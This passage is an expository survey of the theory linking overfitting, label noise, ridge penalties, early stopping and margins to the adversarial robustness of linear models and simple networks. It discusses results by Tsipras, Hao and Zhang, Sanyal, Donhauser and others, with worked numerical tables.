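The table uses r² = 2 and σ² = 1, as in one of the paper's simulations, with an l2 attack of length 2. The values come from the paper's asymptotic formulas, and the last column is the lower bound on the adversarial risk.

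| d/n | Clean risk | Squared l2 norm | Clean risk + 4 × squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 9.6 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 58 |
| 3.4 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 3.1 |

Across the last three rows, the clean risk rises slightly while the bound on the adversarial risk falls by more than half. This is a limited improvement, since the fitted model is more robust because its weights are shrinking towards zero. It is approaching a model that always predicts zero, which has a risk of 3 with or without an attack.

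With n and r fixed, adding features shrinks the l2 norm but leaves the l1 norm roughly constant. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, which is a random n-dimensional subspace when the features are independent Gaussians. The projection keeps a fraction n/d of the squared length, so the l2 norm is r√(n/d). It also spreads that length over all d coordinates, so a typical weight has size r√n/d, and the absolute values of the d weights add up to a constant times r√n, whatever d is. Ribeiro and Schön measured the constant as about 0.8, close to the √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 that Gaussian weights would give, and left the result as a conjecture. With n = 100 and r = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 features lowers the l2 norm from 0.32 to 0.03 and leaves the l1 norm at about 8.

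If the true rule uses a single feature with weight 1, its l1 norm is only 1. The rest of the fitted model's norm comes from estimation error, as with the faint features, and more data or a better method of fitting could remove it.

So far the l1 norm of the weights has stayed flat as features are added, and it grows only if the inputs are rescaled. Dividing every input by √d keeps its Euclidean length roughly constant as d grows. The fitted weights grow by a factor of √d to compensate, so clean predictions don't change. The l2 norm of the weights now levels off instead of falling, and their l1 norm grows like √d. If we instead divide by √(log d), the largest entry of each input stays roughly constant and the l1 norm grows only like √(log d). Either rescaling is equivalent to leaving the inputs unchanged and multiplying the adversary's budget by the factor we divided by.

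In the isotropic model, the clean risk is often lower with fewer features than training examples, so one could argue against using more. Ribeiro and Schön therefore turn to a latent-feature model, in which each feature is a noisy mixture of 20 hidden variables that determine the target. The regression example above is the special case with one hidden variable. With 200 training examples, the clean risk keeps falling as features are added, because the additional noisy measurements improve the estimate of the hidden variables. The l2 adversarial risk also falls under both scalings. The l-infinity adversarial risk grows linearly with d if the input's length is fixed and stays roughly constant if its largest entry is fixed.

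Estimation is not the main cause this time. Their formula for the best linear weights in this model gives a squared l2 norm about 20/d times that of the hidden rule when d is large, so the best predictor's l2 norm falls at the same rate as the fitted one's. If the mixtures are spread over all the features, its l1 norm also behaves like that of the fitted predictor.

Ribeiro and Schön argue that fixing the input's Euclidean length while holding an l-infinity budget constant creates a mismatch, and they find the same mismatch in the examples of Goodfellow and colleagues and of Tsipras and colleagues. It does affect Ribeiro and Schön's own regression example, where a change of 0.01 is about as large as a typical feature value. The criticism seems too strong for the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, because the noise in each weak feature has variance 1 at every d and the attack shrinks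 like 1/√d.

### Could a classifier use better features?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits the robust accuracy of classifiers with very high clean accuracy. A rule that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, with or without an l-infinity attack of any size below 1. Someone who expects attacks would give up five points of clean accuracy for that robustness. More generally, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off entirely to the non-robust features when the loss is linear in the features. The trade-off would disappear without them, but some of them are also useful and hard to replace.

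On real images, dropping weak features can make a linear classifier more robust. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, and an l-infinity attack of size 0.2 cut its test accuracy from 92% to 15%. They reasoned that a pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε, the size of the attack. A classifier trained normally on a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than one trained on attacked examples, though it was less accurate on clean data than one trained on all the pixels.

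*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares principal component analysis, which summarises an image by weighted sums of all its pixels, with a sparse version that uses few pixels in each sum. On MNIST and a two-class image task, classifiers built on the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly under attack and had competitive clean accuracy. The paper's explanation is that sparsity reduces the dual norms.

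However, sparsity cannot help if only weak features remain. If a classifier averages just 100 of the 10,000 weak features, its clean accuracy falls to 62%. The attack of 0.06 still reverses the signal in each of those features, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 38%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real data don't resemble this construction. In four image datasets, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and noisy images, the closest images from different classes were at least three times the usual attack size apart in l-infinity distance. They prove that if whole classes are more than twice the attack size apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. This classifier is generally not linear.

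But distances within a finite dataset are weak evidence about whole classes. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, even the closest of a billion random pairs would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attack size. Such a dataset would easily pass the test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between samples and distributions. Part of their evidence comes from proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

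Sometimes a robust rule exists but no linear classifier can express it. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies inputs that each combine about k of d hidden patterns, with k much smaller than d, where the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. No linear classifier withstands l2 perturbations of order 1/√d, because small pushes on all d patterns add up. A rule that ignores any pattern below a threshold discards most of those pushes and withstands perturbations up to nearly order 1/√k. For d = 10,000 and k = 50, ignoring constants, this raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.14. A two-layer neural network can represent such a rule, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary gradient descent does not find it, even with unlimited data, and that the trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy.

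## Noisy labels fitted without harm to average accuracy

In most of the examples so far, every training label was correct. Real labels contain mistakes and measurement error, so a model that fits every label exactly also fits the errors. A linear model can do this with almost no loss of average accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting, but still be very sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

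Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied targets of the form y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ². They asked when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts nearly as well as w*. They measured this by the excess risk, which is the interpolator's mean squared error on new data minus that of w*.

### Where the noise can go

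The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the data, that is, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, these are simply the feature variances in decreasing order. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the k largest and define two effective ranks for the rest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

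Both ranks count the remaining directions, giving less weight to those with little variance. They equal m when m directions remain with equal variance, and are close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant b times n. The noise then adds to the excess risk, up to constants,

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from storing noise in the weak directions, and it is small when there are effectively many more of these directions than training examples. Estimating the signal adds another error, which is small when r₀/n is small. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero as n grows. When the largest variance is 1, the total variance must therefore be far below n but spread over far more than n directions.

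The model with one informative feature and 100,000 faint ones fits this description well. With n = 1,000 and a total faint variance of 100, r₀ is 101, k* is 1 (if b is at most 100) and R₁ is 100,000. So r₀/n is about 0.1, k*/n is 0.001 and n/R₁ is 0.01. If the targets are x₁ plus noise, fitting the noise exactly adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the error on new data.

How strict the conditions are depends on the dimension. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues considered variances λ_k = k^(−α)·ln^(−β)(k + 1) and found that overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, so the variances must fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. If the dimension is finite and grows faster than n, adding a small, equal variance in every direction is enough, provided that the added total is well below n but not exponentially small.

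These results are for the minimum-l2-norm fit. For other norms, including l1, whether fitting noisy labels harms average accuracy can depend greatly on the type of input distribution, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026).

### Why stored noise makes the weights long

Hao and Zhang kept this setting and added an l2 attack of size α. They assume that the true weights have finite length, so the true rule is robust, with an adversarial risk of α²‖w*‖². The fitted rule's adversarial risk lies between

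excess risk + α²·E‖ŵ‖²

and twice that amount, by the same inequality that Ribeiro and Schön use. The question is therefore how long the fitted weights ŵ become.

To fit a list of noise values e, the minimum-norm interpolator adds Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e to the weights, where X has the training inputs as its rows. The expected squared length of this addition is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. As with the faint features, this trace is about n/T, where T is now the total variance of the directions beyond k*, and Hao and Zhang prove that the expected squared length of the weights is at least a constant times

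nσ²/T.

Benign overfitting requires T to be far below n, which also makes this expression large. By their first theorem, if overfitting is benign and σ² is much larger than T/n, the excess risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed α > 0. The adversarial risk still goes to infinity if the attack size α shrinks as n grows, as long as α² stays well above T/(nσ²).

The table shows the size of the effect in the faint-feature model. The targets are x₁ plus noise of variance 0.1, with n = 1,000, 100,000 faint features and α = 0.5. The values come from the earlier near-orthogonality formulas, which give w₁ = n/(n + T) and a squared tail norm of (n/T)·((1 − w₁)² + σ²).

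| T | Excess risk on clean data | Squared length of the weights | Adversarial risk, at least | Same bound with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 11 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 101 | 25 | 0.25 |

The true rule has an adversarial risk of 0.25, and a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1. The fitted model in the bottom row predicts clean data almost perfectly, but its adversarial risk is about 100 times that of the true rule. With noiseless targets, its adversarial risk would be no higher than the true rule's.

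The divergence can be slow, though. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the variances are λᵢ = i^(−(1+1/√n)) and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). T is then about √n, and the lower bound on the squared length grows like n^(1/4), so the bound becomes ten times larger only with 10,000 times as much data. The constants are also unspecified, so the theorem alone can't be used to determine whether a model fitted to a particular dataset will be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

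They also prove a corresponding result for wide two-layer networks whose weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network is nearly a linear function of its weights.

### What a ridge penalty can recover

A ridge penalty shortens the weights, so it is the obvious repair. Hao and Zhang's second theorem limits how well it can work. It adds the assumptions that the variances and the true weights both decline slowly and that the noise does not swamp the signal. Then, for every penalty λ > 0,

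(excess risk at λ) / (‖w*‖² × excess risk at λ = 0) + (adversarial risk at λ)/α² → ∞.

A weak penalty leaves the weights long. A strong penalty suppresses the true weights in the weaker directions, which reduces accuracy. For penalties in between, the proof gives a lower bound on the product of the clean error and the squared weight length.

The paper's abstract says that the two risks cannot both be small. The theorem is weaker, because it divides the clean risk by the interpolator's clean risk, which itself goes to zero. A ridge estimator can therefore be both accurate and robust without contradicting the theorem, if its clean risk converges more slowly than the interpolator's. This happens in the example with noise variance n^(−1/4) when λ = n^(−0.3), where Hao and Zhang's scaling makes the penalty coefficient nλ if the squared errors are summed. Their upper bound on the clean risk still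 goes to zero, and a short calculation shows that the weights stay bounded.

The faint-feature model has a similar tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy at finite n. At T = 10, a penalty of 90 on the summed squared error lowers the bound on the adversarial risk from 2.7 to 0.24. The clean excess risk becomes about seven times larger but stays below 0.01.

Hao and Zhang also point out that the trade-off can disappear when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, because one can then keep the leading directions and drop the rest. In practice, it is hard to know how many directions to keep.

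### Equal variances make the noise less dangerous

Fitting noisy labels exactly is not enough to produce this kind of brittleness. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, studied maximum-margin classifiers on two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with a fraction η of the training labels flipped. He gives conditions under which the classifier fits the flipped labels exactly and its error still comes close to the unavoidable η. If the spread around the centres is equal in all directions, it is enough for the dimension d to exceed certain powers of the number of training examples n, and for ‖μ‖ to be much larger than (d/n)^(1/4).

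Kondo does not consider attacks, but the effect of an l2 attack is easy to calculate when the spread is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. A linear classifier's error on uncorrupted labels is Φ(−m), where m = ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂, and an l2 attack of size ε raises it to Φ(−(m − ε)). A classifier with a clean error of 0.1% has m ≈ 3.1, so an attack of size 0.5 raises the error only to about 0.5%. Both errors depend on the classifier only through m, so two classifiers with the same clean error have the same error under attack, however many wrong labels each one fitted.

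Here the same length ‖w‖₂ determines both how noisy the score is on ordinary inputs and how far an l2 attack can move it. Faint directions separate the two, so Hao and Zhang's result needs them as well as noise. (An l-infinity attack is a different matter.)

### Mislabelled neighbours

Label noise can also make nonlinear classifiers brittle in a way that does not depend on the length of a weight vector. A classifier that fits a wrong label is wrong at that training point, and an adversary can move nearby inputs onto it.

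Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose that a finite number K of balls of radius ρ/2 cover a share c₁ of the data, that each ball has probability at least c₂/K, and that each contains only one class. Someone flips each training label independently with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(K/(ηc₂))·log(K/δ),

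then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels exactly has an error of at least c₁ under attacks of size ρ. With that many examples, each ball is likely to contain a mislabelled one, and any two points in a ball are at most ρ apart.

For example, suppose that 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 1% of labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, some 760 of them mislabelled, every input is vulnerable with 95% confidence. Clean error can still be zero, because the classifier could be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

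Sanyal and colleagues also show that not fitting the noise can prevent adversarial error. In a one-dimensional construction, a restricted class of rules cannot fit the flipped labels, and the rule in it with the fewest training errors has zero clean and adversarial error. A more flexible class contains rules that fit every label and still have zero clean error, but every rule in it that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

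Their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, agree with the direction of the theory, as networks trained to zero training error became more vulnerable when the share of flipped labels rose. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) read two points off the earlier paper's plot for a DenseNet-121 network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise and a perturbation of 0.001, and also with 10% noise and a perturbation of 0.004.

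Sanyal and colleagues found clearly wrong labels in the original datasets too, by inspecting the training examples that adversarially trained networks had failed to fit. Other examples in this group were correctly labelled but unusual, so the networks had not learned to tell a mistake from a rare case. Removing the wrong labels did not by itself make ordinary training robust.

### A law for any distribution, and its limits

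Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real data come in balls of a single class. They removed that assumption and replaced the balls with a covering number. For a region C of input space, let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it, and let μ(C) be the probability that an input falls in C. If there are at least

(8N/(μ(C)η))·log(2N/δ)

training examples, then with probability 1 − δ every exact fit has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

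This holds for any distribution and any kind of classifier, but it can require far more samples than anyone could collect. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering all possible MNIST images with l-infinity perturbations of 0.2 would take more than 10^784 examples. Counting cubes of side 0.2 in 784 dimensions gives about 10^548, which is also unattainable. Yet the effect appears in the experiments with 50,000 images.

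Real images may occupy a region of much lower dimension. Paleka and Sanyal tested this with the two CIFAR-10 points. If the law explained both points, a fourfold larger perturbation would offset a sevenfold lower noise rate. Then 4^k = 7, so the dimension k would be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

A better proof also cannot close the gap for every classifier. Paleka and Sanyal construct classifiers that fit 1.01^d noisy examples on a high-dimensional sphere exactly, yet have adversarial risk that goes to zero as the dimension d grows. Random points on the sphere are far apart, so the classifier can confine each mistake to a tiny region that few attacks reach. Much of the observed vulnerability must therefore depend on which exact fit the training procedure selects.

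In the faint-feature model with T = 100, two training inputs are typically about 14 apart, so an attack of length 0.5 does not bring an input close to a mislabelled example. The attack still succeeds because fitting a mislabelled example with a linear rule changes the slope of the score everywhere, not only near that example.

The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit CIFAR labels assigned by people. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. Randomly flipped labels at the same rates reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. Human errors are probably less harmful because people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an adversary to exploit. Most of the theory assumes random flips, so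 it probably overstates the harm from ordinary annotation errors.

### Every interpolator in smooth regression

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask how well the best interpolator can do when an adversary can move each new input by up to r. The true function f* is smooth on the d-dimensional unit cube, and the targets are f*(X) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Peng and Yang measure the minimax adversarial risk, the risk of the best estimator on the hardest function in the class of smooth functions.

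They define the degree of interpolation by a tolerance δ. An estimator must come within δ of every training target, so δ = 0 means an exact fit and a larger δ means a looser one. The constraint adds a term to the best achievable risk, namely the average over inputs of

E max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²,

where the maximum runs over the training points within distance r, ξᵢ is the noise at each, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The lower bound has a simple proof. Suppose that the true function is zero everywhere. The estimator must then have a size of at least |ξᵢ| − δ at training point i, and the adversary moves the input to the worst training point within reach.

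Requiring the estimator to fit the training labels to within δ starts to harm adversarial risk when δ falls below the order of √(log n). The largest of n Gaussian errors is about σ√(2 log n), so above that level the constraint barely affects the estimator and doesn't worsen the rate. If δ is constant or grows like a lower power of log n, and r is at least of order n^(−1/d), the adversarial risk can't fall at any polynomial rate n^(−a).

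If δ is at most a constant multiple of σ, the extra term is of order nr^d, roughly the number of training points within the adversary's reach. The risk stops converging once r reaches about n^(−1/d), and diverges when r is somewhat larger. For a Lipschitz function of one variable and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, the best unconstrained estimator keeps its usual rate under attacks of up to about 0.1, while the best near-exact fit keeps it only up to about 0.00001.

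More data can therefore make an interpolator less robust. In one simulation, Peng and Yang raised the number of examples from 80 to 300 under an attack of 0.1. The median adversarial loss of an ordinary local polynomial fit fell from 0.19 to 0.12. The loss rose from 1.23 to 2.25 for a local fit with a singular kernel, which passes through every data point and is still rate-optimal on clean data.

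They also trained a network on 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median clean error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while the error under an attack of 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The standard errors of the final figures are large (0.25 and 1.21), so the finding that error rose more under attack is more reliable than the exact ratio.

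Higher dimension weakens the bound, since nr^d is tiny when d is large and r is below 1. Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a near-interpolating network optimally robust. That is correct for rates with d fixed, but gives little information about networks that take thousands of inputs. The sphere construction of Paleka and Sanyal suggests the same.

### Is noise the cause?

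The proofs use noise in different ways, and removing it has different consequences.

| Result | What noise does in the proof | If the labels have no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, benign overfitting | Adds the error terms k*/n and n/R_{k*} | A small r₀/n is enough for a small clean risk |
| Hao and Zhang, minimum-norm fit | Adds about nσ²/T to the squared length of the weights | Fails: the weights are no longer than the true ones |
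| Hao and Zhang, ridge | Makes weak penalties unsafe | Fails: even with no penalty, the adversarial risk stays bounded |
| Sanyal and colleagues, balls | Puts a wrong label in every ball | Fails: the true rule is an exact fit and may be robust |
| Paleka and Sanyal, covering number | Puts wrong labels near a large share of inputs | Fails for the same reason |
| Peng and Yang, all interpolators | Forces spikes at the training points | Fails: the best exact fit reaches the optimal rate |

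Every brittleness result in the table depends on noise, but Sanyal and colleagues prove one without it. They place the classes on discs around grid points so that a straight line separates them. Every line that separates the classes has an adversarial error of at least 0.05%, while a rule based on whether the nearest grid point is odd or even is perfectly accurate and robust. The guaranteed error is tiny, so the result proves that brittleness is possible without noise but gives little evidence of how common it is.

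The sign labels in the faint-feature model are a stronger counterexample. Hao and Zhang assume that the average target is a linear function of the input, which is not true of correct ±1 labels. The variance of the residuals from the best linear fit, 1 − 2/π or about 0.36, then replaces σ² in nσ²/T. At T/n = 0.01, this gives the tail norm of about 6.0 found earlier, even though every label is correct.

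## Noiseless Gaussian data, where ridge regression beats exact fitting

When real-valued targets contain no noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is never longer than the true weights, which is why Hao and Zhang regard it as robust. Donhauser and colleagues find that a model that fits the same data less closely can be even more robust. Researchers use the term robust overfitting for cases where, past some point, fitting the training data more closely makes a model less robust on new data.

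### Two parts of the error

In the regression model, the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the target is ⟨w*, x⟩, where the true weights w* have length 1. The theory applies in the limit where n and d grow with d/n fixed, and simulations with 1,000 training examples closely match it. The adversary's l2 attacks have size ε and must preserve the label, so they can only move an input at right angles to w*.

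Let A be the distance between w* and the part of the fitted weights that lies along it (the parallel error), and let B be the length of the orthogonal part w⊥ (the orthogonal error). On a clean input the prediction error is Gaussian with variance

R = A² + B²,

which is the standard risk. The attack can add εB to the absolute error on any input. Squaring the total and averaging gives the robust risk,

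R + 2ε·√(2/π)·B·√R + ε²B²,

where √(2/π) comes from the average absolute value of a Gaussian. Standard risk counts the two parts equally, but robust risk gives more weight to the orthogonal part, because both extra terms contain B as a factor and vanish when B is zero.

Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of w* that keeps a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*. The inner product of a projection with the original vector equals the projection's squared length, so the fitted weight along w* is n/d. This gives A² = (1 − n/d)² and B² = (n/d)(1 − n/d). At d/n = 2, both are 0.25 and the standard risk is 0.50. With ε = 0.4, the robust risk is 0.50 + 0.23 + 0.04, or about 0.77.

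The result also applies without an adversary. Donhauser and colleagues show that the robust risk is an upper bound on the error when the mean of the inputs shifts by up to ε in a direction orthogonal to w*.

### What a ridge penalty exchanges

Ridge regression here minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₂². With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.1 is equivalent to λ = 100 if the squared errors are summed instead of averaged. At d/n = 2, setting λ = 0.1 raises A² from 0.25 to 0.294 and lowers B² from 0.25 to 0.212. The standard risk rises slightly, to 0.506, while the robust risk falls from 0.766 to 0.749.

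A small ridge penalty hardly changes the standard risk because it moves the weights at right angles to the existing error. The interpolator fits every training score exactly, so its error w* − ŵ is orthogonal to every training input, and the penalty moves the weights only within the span of those inputs. By Pythagoras, moving them a small distance η adds only η² to the standard risk. But B² falls in proportion to η, and A² rises by nearly the same amount. The robust risk depends more heavily on B than on A, so it falls.

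For every d/n above 1 and every ε above zero, some positive penalty therefore lowers the robust risk. But any positive penalty raises the standard risk, so someone who tuned λ on clean data would set it to zero and miss this improvement.

Donhauser and colleagues say that a ridge penalty reduces the orthogonal error faster than it increases the parallel error. This is true of the lengths A and B when d is well above 2n, but not of their squares. At d/n = 8, a penalty of 1 lowers B from 0.331 to 0.290 and raises A from 0.875 to 0.890. B is much shorter than A, so a similar change in its square changes its length more.

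The table gives values from their formula for ε = 0.4, with the penalty that minimises the robust risk.

| d/n | Standard risk, exact fit | Robust risk, exact fit | Best λ | Standard risk at best λ | Robust risk at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 3.6 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 60 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1, whether or not it is attacked. Under attack, the interpolator's risk is already above 1 at d/n = 4. At d/n = 8, the best ridge model's risk under attack is only slightly below 1. Its weight vector has a norm of only about 0.04, so most of its robustness comes from predicting values close to zero.

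Ridge regression can have lower robust risk than exact fitting even without noise, but noise can make the difference much larger. At d/n = 2, with noise of variance 0.2 in the training targets, the best ridge penalty lowers robust risk from the interpolator's 1.13 to 0.86. The reduction is 0.27, compared with 0.02 without noise. At d/n = 8, the reductions are about 0.15 with noise and 0.09 without.

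### Stopping early instead

Gradient descent from zero reaches the interpolator only at the end of training. Before then, its weight vectors are shorter and resemble ridge solutions. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance s, ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the true weight, and gradient flow stopped at time t recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−ts). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that with t = 1/λ the stopped model's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

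Donhauser and colleagues cite this link to argue that early stopping also improves robustness, though they list a formal proof as future work. The bound alone doesn't prove it, because it concerns clean risk and its factor of 1.69 is far larger than the 3% improvement at d/n = 2. But the geometric argument also applies to early stopping, because gradient descent keeps the weights in the span of the training inputs. Stopping slightly before convergence therefore also moves the weights at right angles to the interpolator's error and shortens w⊥.

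How well this works depends on the attack. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) studies gradient descent with unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. The adversary can move inputs in any direction, including along w*. Against l2 attacks, some stopping time always gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.69 of the best linear model's. The clean-risk bound has the same factor, and the proof again compares the stopped model with a ridge estimator. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best stopping time is exactly optimal.

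In that equal-variance case, though, the true weights w* are optimal as long as the attack size ε is below about 0.8, so there is no reason to stop training early at ε = 0.4. The regression gain that Donhauser and colleagues found at that attack size depends on having too few examples to recover w*.

Scetbon and Dohmatob also construct an attack that no stopping time defends well against. Two features have true weights 0.1 and 1, and the adversary can move the first feature by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1, with a joint limit on the two. A good defence is to ignore the first feature, which loses little accuracy and leaves an adversarial risk of about 0.04. When the features have equal variances, gradient descent shrinks both weights by the same factor, so it cannot drop one and keep the other. Even at the best stopping time, its risk is about 0.91. Giving each feature a learning rate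 suited to the attack fixes this case.

### Classification under l-infinity attacks

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues keep the Gaussian inputs but label each one by the sign of its first feature. They test the models under label-preserving l-infinity attacks, and robust risk now means the share of test inputs misclassified under attack.

Ordinary training does not produce a robust model in this setting. With 8,000 features, weights that vary like Gaussian draws have an l1 norm about 71 times their l2 norm, so an attack of size 0.1 shifts the score by about seven standard deviations. In the paper's simulations with more features than examples, the robust risk reached its maximum, and a ridge penalty did not reduce it.

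They therefore train by minimising the logistic loss under the worst perturbation of each input, plus a ridge penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, the weights approach the direction of the robust maximum-margin classifier. That classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, even after the worst perturbation.

The main experiment used n = 1,000, d/n = 8 and ε = 0.1. With a weak enough penalty, the model classified every perturbed training example correctly. Weakening the penalty well beyond that point increased the margin on the training data but substantially raised both the standard and the robust risk on new data. Running unpenalised gradient descent for too long had the same effect, and stopping it early avoided the increase in risk.

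The training attack was one possible cause, because a perturbation of 0.1 can push the first feature across zero in about 8% of examples, which in effect gives them wrong labels. But repeating the training with label-preserving perturbations gave similar robust risks, and the penalised model was still better than the maximum-margin one.

They also derive exact limits for both risks when n and d grow together and the attack shrinks like 1/√d. Computing these limits requires solving a small optimisation problem numerically, so the evidence that the penalty helps comes from the computed curves, which the simulations match, rather than from a general inequality like the one for regression.

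Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a related theorem about clean error when labels are drawn at random from a logistic model. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the best possible classification error, while any classifier that fits all the labels needs exponentially many. This randomness in the labels is a form of noise, so the theorem does not explain the noiseless experiments.

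Donhauser and colleagues also tried early stopping on networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell 1s from 3s in 2,000 MNIST images. They first discarded images that were slow to fit, to remove likely labelling errors. Stopping early still improved robust accuracy by up to a few percentage points. They compared the final model with the one that had the best test accuracy during training, which makes early stopping look somewhat better than it would in practice.

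### Smallest margins and average margins

A larger margin on attacked training data can make a classifier less robust. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the maximum-margin fit spreads its weight over too many features.

A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so the logistic loss is nearly linear. Minimising the loss then amounts to maximising the average margin over the training set, minus ε times the l1 norm of w⊥. With a weak penalty, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and the fit maximises the smallest margin instead.

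The true rule has a large average margin, about 0.8, but a small minimum margin, because the smallest value of |x₁| among 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. To get a larger minimum margin, a classifier has to use the other 7,999 features to raise the scores of examples near the boundary.

By a rough calculation, raising one example's score by 1 using only those other features takes a weight vector with an l2 norm of about 0.011, which is small because the input's own l2 norm is large. The vector's l1 norm is about 0.8. This correction barely affects an l2 criterion, but it lets an l-infinity attack of size 0.1 shift the score of every test input by 0.08. The training examples are nearly orthogonal, so the classifier needs a separate correction for each one.

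In the simulations, the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm rose and fell with the robust risk as the penalty changed. Penalised models had larger average margins and smaller minimum margins. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it, since a penalty changes several things at once. The choice of true rule also matters, because a rule that uses a single feature favours any method that concentrates its weight. The regression result does not depend on this choice, because rotating the inputs leaves it unchanged.

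Part of the trouble could be that gradient descent favours a small l2 norm, while resisting the attack calls for a small l1 norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) found this mismatch harmful when the true rule is sparse. But switching norms does not remove the problem with maximum margins. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) studied the classifier that maximises the margin relative to the l1 norm, on noiseless Gaussian data and without attacks. When the true rule uses one feature, this classifier's error falls only like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, while methods that maximise the average margin under an l1 limit achieve a rate of about n^(−1/2). Stojanovic and colleagues give the same explanation, that the maximum-margin classifier overfits the examples near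 the boundary.

### Wrong labels that lower the robust risk

If the robust maximum-margin solution causes high robust risk, anything that keeps training away from it could help, including wrong labels. Donhauser and colleagues flipped between 1.5% and 50% of the training labels, with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and no ridge penalty. Flipping a moderate share of the labels lowered the robust risk.

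When few labels are flipped, a linear rule can still fit every attacked example, and training ends at the maximum-margin solution. Once enough are flipped that no linear rule can fit them all, the training loss stays above zero and training ends closer to the average-margin solution. Label noise helps here once the model can no longer fit it, whereas in Hao and Zhang's model noise does harm because the interpolator fits it using weights with a large norm.

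Very large training attacks that may cross the true boundary have a similar effect, because they can also make an exact fit impossible. Neither is a sensible defence. At every noise level in the experiment, a well-chosen ridge penalty gave a lower robust risk than training without one.

### How accurate are these models on clean data?

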